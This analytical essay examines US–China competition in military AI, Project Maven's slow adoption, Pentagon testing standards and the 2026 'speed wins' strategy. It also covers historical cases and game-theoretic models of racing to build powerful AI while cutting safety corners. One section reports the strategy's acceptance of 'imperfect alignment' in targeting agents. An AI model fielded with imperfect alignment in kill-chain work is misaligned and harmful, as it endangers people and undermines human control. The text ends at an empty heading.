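# US–China competition in military AI and the effect of testing standards on the pace of adoption

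## What it means to field and test military AI

The United States and China are both adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting drone footage to drafting memos. The Pentagon, the US defence department, is responsible for this work on the American side and has called itself the Department of War since 2025. Its counterpart is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as China's armed forces are collectively known. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 treats the contest as a race won by whoever puts AI into service fastest. This view rests on the idea of a first-mover advantage, which is the gain from having a capability before a rival does, beyond the gain from having it at all.

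Critics doubt that an early system brings any such gain if soldiers leave it switched off or if it is brittle, meaning that it fails sharply when conditions differ from those of its training and testing. Much of the dispute is therefore about testing standards, which are rules or agreed methods that set what a developer or user must show about a system, and under what conditions, before or during its use. Such standards might slow the spread of military AI, speed it up, or change which systems spread.

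### From demonstration to daily use

Project Maven, the best-known US military AI programme, shows how long the gap between building a tool and using it can be. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes how it began. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, to approve the project in April 2017, when no soldier yet had the tool.

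Fielding means giving a system to the units that will use it. Maven was fielded by the end of the same year, with special operators in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it worked badly because the software judged each frame of video separately. It found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked far too much. Manson said the analysts soon stopped using it and the operators disconnected it.

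Adoption means regular use across a force, with the training, data and procedures this requires. In Somalia it began only after Project Maven sent someone who understood how analysts watched drone feeds. He or she sat with the analysts, persuaded them to try the software again and helped settle questions such as whether it should mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the shoulder. During a live raid, the algorithm then detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, Kraus notes, more than half of its detections were wrong. By 2018 Maven had reached over 60 sites, many of which had reluctant users. It spread through the services only after 2022, when a US Army corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine.

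By then Maven was more than a detector. Palantir had built the Maven Smart System, which brings sensor feeds, detections and the steps of approving a strike into a single display. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, the head of the agency then managing the programme put its users at about 20,000. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a formal "program of record". So fielding took about eight months from approval, while wide adoption took more than four years. The comparison is rough because the product changed so much in that time, but it is a reason not to treat a fielding date as the date on which a military began to benefit.

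The accuracy figures from those early months can also mislead. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which places the first deployment in the Middle East, reports about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. A tool can reach that accuracy even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose a camera yields 1,000 image patches, 50 of which contain a person, and a detector flags 100 patches and is right about 40 of them. Under the definitions in *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's procedures for the operational testing of AI, the detector's recall is 80 per cent because it found 40 of the 50 people. Its precision is only 40 per cent because 60 of its 100 alerts were false. Its accuracy is 93 per cent because it also correctly passed over 890 empty patches. A developer may therefore quote 93 per cent accuracy for a tool that gives analysts more false alerts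 than correct ones.

### What the systems do

Intelligence analysis, Maven's original job, remains a main use because software can look through more video, satellite imagery and text than people can. Targeting support builds on this analysis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to find possible targets, narrow them to lawful ones, rank them and assign them to firing units. With about 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. This comparison covers efficiency but not error rates.

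Another group consists of drones and boats that steer themselves or coordinate with one another. The projects in Manson's book include an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea and a set of more than 30 boats that communicate autonomously. Planning tools forecast events, compare courses of action and allocate forces. AI for office work attracts less attention but may reach the most people. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial chatbots for research and formatting documents.

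The PLA wants much the same things. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of its public requests for AI-related proposals from 2023 and 2024. These included requests for tools to detect ships and submarines, predict political unrest, fuse intelligence by target location, and control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In another document, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the PLA sought a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced workable systems. Reuters, after its own review of patents and procurement records, called the extent of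 China's deployment a state secret.

These uses rely on two kinds of software. A narrow model does one job, such as finding vehicles in overhead images, and learns it from examples that people have labelled. Its answers are right or wrong, so a tester can score them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. It can summarise a report, write code or propose a plan, and these tasks often have no single correct answer. Companies also replace these models every few months, so a version may be out of use by the time a careful trial of it ends. Maven now contains both kinds. Manson told Hendrix that Maven combined image recognition with large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, in operations against Iran.

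### Who tests, and when

The US government calls the checks on a system TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Developmental testing comes first, when the maker and the programme office check whether the system meets its specification and fix what does not work. Since February 2025 they have had a dedicated guide for AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Department of Defense's research and engineering office.

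Operational testing has ordinary military users try the system in realistic conditions. Its results can contradict the developer's because, as Wallin (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points out, technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Each service has an agency that runs these trials. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee them independently, but the Pentagon has since cut it back. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, describes the director as the defence secretary's senior adviser on such tests. According to the DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a handbook from the Pentagon's acquisition university, DOT&E must report to the secretary and to Congress before a major programme moves beyond low-rate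 production, assessing whether the trials were adequate and whether they confirm that the item is fit for combat. This requirement gives the office its leverage, but it suits aircraft and tanks, which leave a factory in batches, better than software, which has no equivalent production stage.

The reliability of an AI test depends largely on who has seen the test data. Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train a model on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers withhold a fourth set, because a developer who has seen the test data can prepare a model to pass without making it any better in the field. This set shares no items with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. The testers must also assess whether the system's users can predict what it will do, have confidence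 in it, and notice when it goes wrong.

Those last checks address two human errors. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should overrule it. An officer in Manson's book recalls agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The other error is ignoring a tool that works. Calibrated trust avoids both, since it means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the task at hand warrants. Probasco found something close to it in the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

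The remaining stage is monitoring in use, which AI needs more than most equipment does. A shell behaves much the same after ten years, but a recognition model can get worse when the weather or the enemy's vehicles change, even if its code does not. The manual requires plans for detecting this drift, criteria that trigger fresh testing, and support for falling back on an earlier version. It also requires testers to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems (first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), wherever that policy applies. But as issued in December 2024, the manual excludes generative AI, including the language models inside Maven, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

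Maven's teams built, tested, gathered feedback and released in repeated cycles rather than passing through these stages in order. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the older practice, in which each organisation finishes its part before handing over to the next, often yields digital systems that are obsolete before they are fielded. At the 18th Airborne Corps, each of Maven's cycles lasted 90 days. Probasco describes the corps's exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, as the operational tests within each cycle. A contractor also ran continuous evaluation. The testing was extensive and closely involved users, but it lacked independence because the people judging the product were also helping to build it.

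The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, also issues guidance on testing AI and helps develop common tools for it. The office houses the Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs that programme.

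### The Chinese counterpart

China has a comparable sequence on paper. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) announced regulations of 56 articles that took effect on 10 February 2022. According to Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*, they cover performance testing, combat trials and in-service assessments. These match the American stages fairly well. The regulations are also meant to reflect "intelligentisation", the PLA's word for bringing AI and similar technology into its forces. A Beijing military researcher told Chan, in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, that their main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision, as the consumer of the weapons. That gives users power over manufacturers, which is a different kind of check from DOT&E's reports to a legislature and the military's own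 leadership.

Little is public about how the PLA applies these rules to AI, though Chinese authors do write about weaknesses in its testing. *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024), which appears to come from a PLA unit in Beijing, describes building digital models of terrain and equipment for an operational trial. It reports that the method was quicker and cheaper than a trial with real equipment, but the method was tried on only one unnamed item. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the AI systems in their 9,000 documents performed in tests or in service.

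### Four ways a standard can affect pace

The most obvious effect of testing standards is delay, because trials take time, test ranges and skilled staff, and a finished system goes unused while they run. The length of the delay depends on how the standard is designed. Wallin, for instance, argues that test-safety rules should account for the different risk to life when a vehicle has no crew, which would make trials more efficient without making them less demanding.

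Testing can also speed adoption by raising users' confidence. The time from starting a project to relying on it is the time needed to build the system, test it and gain users' trust. If six more months of trials cut a year from the time users take to trust the system, adoption would come six months sooner. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the Pentagon, in its March memo on Maven, promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability along with a rapid extension of access. But Maven was already in wide use against Iran before those standards were due, so the case is not evidence that testing gained users' trust. In Somalia, patient help and one striking success seem to have done so.

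A testing standard also keeps out systems that would have failed, which spares units the training spent on a bad tool and the accidents and lasting distrust it causes. Fewer systems then reach the force, but a larger share of them may stay in use, so the number fielded would grow more slowly while the number adopted might not. The risk is that a standard rejects a system that would have improved. Maven's first detector would probably have failed any serious threshold for false alarms, and its makers learned what was wrong with it by having analysts use it. A rule that allows limited trials and requires proof that a system works before wider release would have hindered Maven less than one that bars all use without that proof.

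Finally, a rival can use a country's published testing standards to judge how cautious it is. The Pentagon's manual is public, so the PLA can learn from it what American testers require and which kinds of AI they do not yet know how to test. This might reassure a rival and make it feel less pressure to hurry, or the rival might see a chance to get ahead. The summary in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) of a paper by American, Chinese and other experts leans towards the view that openness reassures rivals, and recommends that states publish parts of their approach. Rivals can also see signs of haste. Many PLA requests set deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues cite these deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing.

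These effects can work against one another within a single programme, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. How long a trial must last depends on statistics and test capacity. Finding out whether its results persuade soldiers requires experiments on people, while the record of systems that failed in combat shows the value of filtering. A rival's inferences are the hardest to observe, and the evidence about them consists largely of formal models, Chinese writings and the conduct of diplomats.

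## The case for being first: strategy documents and military history

Testing would not be worth the delay if early fielding decided who wins, because each month of trials would mean a month without the added military strength. The Pentagon's current AI strategy comes close to this view. In the six-page memorandum, which he signed on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins".

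### What the January 2026 strategy orders

The Department of War (2026) argues that because American companies keep releasing better models, a force whose models are "months or years old" wastes a national strength. Hegseth therefore told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying future models. He also launched seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software, and wanted the intended users of each to hold a first demonstration within six months. Every service, command and agency had to name at least three of its own projects to follow their example.

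Hegseth put "test and evaluation and certification" on his list of "blockers" to eliminate. The list also includes limits on data sharing, slow contracting and hiring, and authorisations to operate, the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not in statute, including those in the Pentagon's own testing manuals. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX's Texas headquarters that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks".

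The rest of the strategy depends on the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what its makers and users intend. In that sense, he accepts that some systems will misbehave. He does not estimate either risk or name any kind of system for which imperfect alignment might be the greater one, although the seven projects include both chatbots for office staff and software agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The claim is easy to accept for a chatbot that formats memos, but it needs an argument when applied to an agent that helps choose targets, and the memorandum gives none other than the race itself.

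Hegseth wants officials to manage "cycle time and adoption rates" as "decisive variables", and future funding will depend mainly on figures for usage and mission impact. Usage is a better measure than the number of systems bought, and it would have exposed Maven's early failure in Somalia. But usage figures don't distinguish calibrated trust from automation bias, since an officer who accepts every alert also produces high usage figures. A good measure of mission impact could make up for this, and the CDAO has to devise one.

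Much of the argument predates the present administration. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in 2021. *AI and Warfare*, the chapter on combat, warned of "the risk of not pivoting fast enough", asked senior officials to accept more risk, and set 2025 as the date by which the armed forces should be ready for AI. *Foundations of Future Defense*, another chapter, called for at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development, when by the staff's rough estimate the Pentagon was spending about $1.5 billion on core AI. The commissioners did not regard assurance as an obstacle, and their *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on it called "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". Over the following five years the case for speed changed little, but testing, which had been part of the plan, came to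 be seen as one of the obstacles to it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* is sympathetic to the 2026 strategy. It argues that the Pentagon has rarely failed to invent things but has failed to get them into general use, and that the strategy addresses this weakness by forcing every part of the department to copy what works. The institute still wants each waiver to come with continuous evaluation of the system concerned, and wants the department to track how long it takes to undo a bad update. These requirements are also testing standards, but they apply after release instead of before it.

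### Four ways an early start might become a lead

A country that is the only one with a useful tool benefits from it until a rival gets it too. A lasting lead requires an advantage that a rival cannot get by starting later. The phrase "speed wins" covers at least four different ideas of what that advantage might be.

The most familiar argument for being first is that AI speeds up decisions in combat. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, use the term "operational velocity" for the way AI shortens the cycle of sensing, analysing and responding. This gives a lasting lead only if decision time is what limits operations, if the quick decisions are about as good as the slow ones, and if the rival cannot speed up as well. On the first condition, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites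 a US intelligence official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. Processing a target is not the same as striking it, and some days must have been far busier than the average. Even so, the capacity of 1,000 a day before Claude was added was already well above the average number struck, so the limit probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth hitting. Steckler concludes that the faster targeting brought no strategic success.

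Another argument for being first is that a force learns by using its tools. Hegseth writes of "learning speed" and wants feedback from operators within days. The lead lasts if the lessons carry over to later systems and a rival cannot learn them from exercises or observation. Some lessons do, such as how to arrange a screen or when an analyst needs a second opinion, but lessons about one model's errors stop being useful when that model is replaced. The strategy makes this kind of learning harder, because a force that replaces its models within 30 days of each release gives its operators little time to find out where any of them fails. Learning from use also requires someone to record the failures and compare them with what happened, which is a form of testing.

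Hegseth claims a data advantage from two decades of military and intelligence operations that "no other military can replicate". This advantage, if it exists, comes from having fought for 20 years, not from fielding AI early. It lasts only if the data is usable and relevant to the next war. American forces spent much of those two decades fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and footage of pickup trucks does little to teach a model to recognise Chinese warships. Hegseth complained in the SpaceX speech that too much of the data was "stranded". Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI programme, who said in 2024 that its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. He also cites a naval technology officer's estimate that the US Navy keeps only a tiny share of what its warships record. An enemy can also spoil data. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use inflatable decoys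 and heat-masking cloaks, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data.

The last argument is that moving first gives a military time to rebuild its tactics around the tool. Hegseth wants planners to ask how they would have designed each procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now risk losing their funding. The 2021 commission likewise warned that a force with good technology and the wrong operating concepts would still be at a disadvantage. An early start gives a lasting lead only if the rebuilding takes years and a rival cannot shorten it by copying the result. Starting early does help, because tactics for a system cannot be developed until someone has it. But a few units with a few systems can do much of that work, so the argument supports early trials with real users much more than early release to the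 whole force.

CSET (2021) raises an objection that applies to all four. The belief that victory goes to whoever uses AI most and soonest overlooks the new vulnerabilities and costs it brings. A force that adopts AI first also becomes dependent on it first, and its rival can study that dependence.

### Carriers, battleships and the cost of reorganising

History offers a partial test of these ideas. The best-known framework for it is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory holds that adopting any major military innovation requires money and organisational capital. The money needed, chiefly the price of each unit, is lower where civilian buyers also want the technology. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. According to a *Book Review* in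 the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz measures it by how broadly a force defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago it last lost a major war or its country changed regime. The last measure assumes that organisations grow rigid as they age.

The cost of a military innovation and the reorganisation it requires affect the balance of power differently. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Innovations that require deep reorganisation spread slowly, so a state that manages the change keeps its advantage for longer, and the leading power may well fail to manage it.

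The aircraft carrier scores high on both. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Royal Navy invented it in 1918 and was also the best in the world at using battleships. Its admirals therefore valued carriers for aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and came to use the carrier as a floating airfield with striking power of its own. Carriers were hard to copy even for navies that understood the idea, because crews had to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with a fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the 2010 book, notes that it had both the money and naval experts who had studied Germany's experience. By 2018 China had worked at carrier operations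 for two decades and was only beginning to be good at them.

Horowitz rates the all-big-gun battleship as medium in both its financial and organisational demands. Britain launched the first, HMS *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and Germany launched its own in 1908. A navy that already had battleships needed better ones but not a new way of fighting, so any rival with shipyards could follow. Nuclear weapons are costly but require little organisational change, and the American monopoly on them lasted four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) adds that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without secrets stolen from the American programme, so the American rush to build the bomb also helped its rival catch up.

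Countries have often gained little from being the first to have a technology, but have sometimes gained a great deal from being the first to reorganise around it. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, and Prussia was the first to combine them to move and supply an army quickly. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany had a better idea of how to use them together, and France fell within six weeks. Of the four mechanisms, these cases most support the idea that being early gives a military time to rebuild its tactics. They give very little support to the case for having each new model within 30 days.

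The implications for AI depend on how it is used. When Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018, he expected commercial AI to spread quickly and give short leads, because companies everywhere have reasons to copy it. Systems with no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, might give longer ones. He also noted that Project Maven fitted easily into the existing force because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any high-status career. Swarms of cheap aircraft do, and he blamed this sort of resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. If he is right, the AI that is easiest to field gives the shortest lead. Even Maven took more than four years to reach wide use, so more disruptive systems could take much longer.

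The 2026 strategy leaves out the role of testing in the theory. Horowitz writes that senior officers' trust in a technology, and so their use of it, depends partly on whether its behaviour is predictable and explainable. He adds that leading militaries will need trained people to check the quality and reliability of AI. On this view, a competent testing workforce is part of the organisational capital that lets a military adopt AI, and cutting that workforce to gain speed would deplete this capital, the scarcer resource.

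The *Book Review* objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, which invites the circular argument that a state had the capacity because it succeeded. It also objects that he sets the bar for adopting carriers so high that France's *Charles de Gaulle* counts as a failure. In addition, his cases all begin with innovations that turned out to matter, so they cannot show how often a military hurried to adopt something that turned out to be useless, which is the figure most needed to judge a policy of haste.

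### Spread against invention

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole countries. Steckler summarises Ding's work on the "innovation fallacy", the mistake of judging a country's prospects by what it invents. A general-purpose technology such as electricity has uses in nearly every industry, and the gains go to the society that spreads it most widely. Its army then draws on engineers, suppliers and recruits who already know the tools.

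Figures from the industrial revolution in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) show how much early adoption can matter. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. China's share of the world's manufactured goods fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent by 1900, when Europe's share was 62 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But the laggards were decades behind, so these figures don't show how much a delay of three or six months would matter.

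Ding's argument also shifts attention to the parts of a military that change slowly. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives the example of the Army's fitness test, where technology was not the difficulty. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013, tried one out in 2017, made it official in 2022, and replaced it with another in 2025. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly describes the American shortfall in military AI as institutional. Horowitz told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that he feared American companies would lead in breakthroughs while the US government lagged in using them, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster".

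The Foreign Policy Research Institute and Steckler both start from the view that widespread adoption matters, but they differ over testing. The institute welcomes the fact that compliance can no longer block fielding. Steckler counts testing requirements among his eight barriers to adoption but would modernise them, because he thinks that gutting the Pentagon's test capacity could itself discourage adoption and that trust will decide how widely soldiers use AI. They disagree over whether soldiers will rely on a system that nobody has shown to work, which cannot be settled from the history of technology.

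### Whether it is an arms race

Hegseth also refers to "the AI arms race" in his memorandum. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the term is wrong. He uses the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more roughly comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. The naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War meets this definition. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which was too little for military AI to count as an arms race.

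Those figures are out of date. The White House Office of Management and Budget has requested $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, an increase of 44 per cent. According to DefenseScoop (2026), this includes $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". That is about 3.6 per cent of the total, and the category is much wider than AI. If Congress agrees, American spending will easily pass Wallace's growth threshold. His test also requires that the other side's spending grow abnormally at the same time and that the rivalry cause the growth, and an American budget request can't establish either. Scharre's objection is weaker than it was in 2021, but it still holds for AI alone.

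He does not deny that the competition is dangerous, but he prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe and provoke a response. His main example is speed in combat. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved Maven, asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were worse than people but faster. Each side might then automate more to keep up, and both could end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage over the other. This weakens the argument for the first of the four mechanisms, because a lead in decision speed lasts only until the other side gives up as much human control.

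The word "race" matters because people who believe they are in one may skip steps. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over finishing the tests. No foreign rival was involved, so the case illustrates the danger of haste but is not evidence that fear of China causes it.

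Scharre later used the term "adoption competition". In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said that finding the best way to use a technology matters more in military revolutions than getting it first. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest with China is not a race and not worth running. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* responds that there are two kinds of race. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish and a permanent winner. It says AI has no clear finish, but argues that the United States must still keep ahead because even a very brief difference in capability could have long-lasting consequences.

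### Whether faster progress makes a short lead count

The best answer to the historical cases is that aircraft carriers took decades to mature, while AI models change within months. A lag that would not have mattered in 1925 might therefore be serious now.

The military value of a lead in AI depends on how fast the technology improves. If the military usefulness of the best available AI multiplies by a factor *g* each year, a force that is *t* years behind has systems that are weaker by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. If usefulness doubles every year, a three-month lag leaves the leader 19 per cent ahead. If it grows tenfold every year, the same lag leaves the leader 78 per cent ahead. A testing rule that holds each new model for 90 days instead of 30 puts a force a further 60 days behind. This gives a rival that does not wait an extra advantage of 12 per cent at the slower rate and 46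 per cent at the faster one.

These numbers are illustrative, and *g* is the hard one to estimate. It stands for usefulness in the field, which may not rise as quickly as a model's scores. A better model doesn't help a unit that lacks the data connections, training or will to use it. Aaron Estes, a security company executive and former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", a three-month gap can disappear if the other side is better at using them. Fast progress also reduces the benefit of starting early, because a military that begins two years late can buy the current model and skip the earlier ones, while the early adopter has to keep replacing what it has. The lead then depends on updating quickly and safely. A force with a fast, trusted way of checking each new version has an advantage over one that must either wait or deploy it without knowing whether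 it is reliable.

A short lead could still be decisive if a war broke out while it lasted, as in 1940, or if AI sped up the work of improving AI until the follower could no longer catch up. Horowitz raised a similar possibility in 2018, writing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle a broad range of problems as people do, might lock in the first country's position. He thought it unlikely, though, that any country would get so far ahead before others caught up. He made that forecast when AI was progressing much more slowly, so it deserves less weight now than his historical analysis.

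Even a large lead might not be usable against a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that no AI could let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival, he says, can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep other means of delivery. The attacker would also be relying on an enormously complex plan that it could never test in the real world.

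## What models of arms races say about speed and testing

A military that spends a month on trials may lose its lead if its rival doesn't test, but if both sides test, neither falls behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rushing makes sense under that pressure. Most of the models concern a race to build AI far more powerful than a targeting tool, where a failure would harm everyone rather than one army. Much of their reasoning still applies to systems such as Maven, but their numbers don't.

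### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems are never used.

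A team receives 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* = 2, the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

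Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

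They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and for teams that know every team's capability. In the second case, the result depends on *Δ*, the leader's margin over the next team.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if *μ* is low | *μ* is high from | Chance of disaster if *μ* is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | *en* | 0 |
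| Its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

Some sample values make the formulas easier to read.

| Chance of disaster when each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
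|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

Enmity always increases the danger, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and all five are rarely weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. This matters for military AI because the US and China each buy from several competing companies.

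Teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. When teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival drops its precautions to stay ahead. But if enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last column, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

The model also implies, though Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this, that a strict testing standard can benefit a side that adopts it alone, provided that its rival believes the commitment. Suppose two teams have full enmity and *μ* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster and each team has a 25 per cent chance of winning safely. If one team binds itself to complete safety and its rival can see this, the rival's best reply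 is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, since it no longer has to cut as much to win. The chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent, and the bound team's chance of a safe win rises to 33 per cent. If the rival does not believe the commitment and stays at 0.5, the bound team's chance of a safe win drops to 12.5 per cent. Even when the commitment is believed, the rival benefits more, as its own chance of a safe win rises to 54 per cent, so a government that cares only about its position relative to the rival would refuse to bind itself.

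### Luck, and what rivals know

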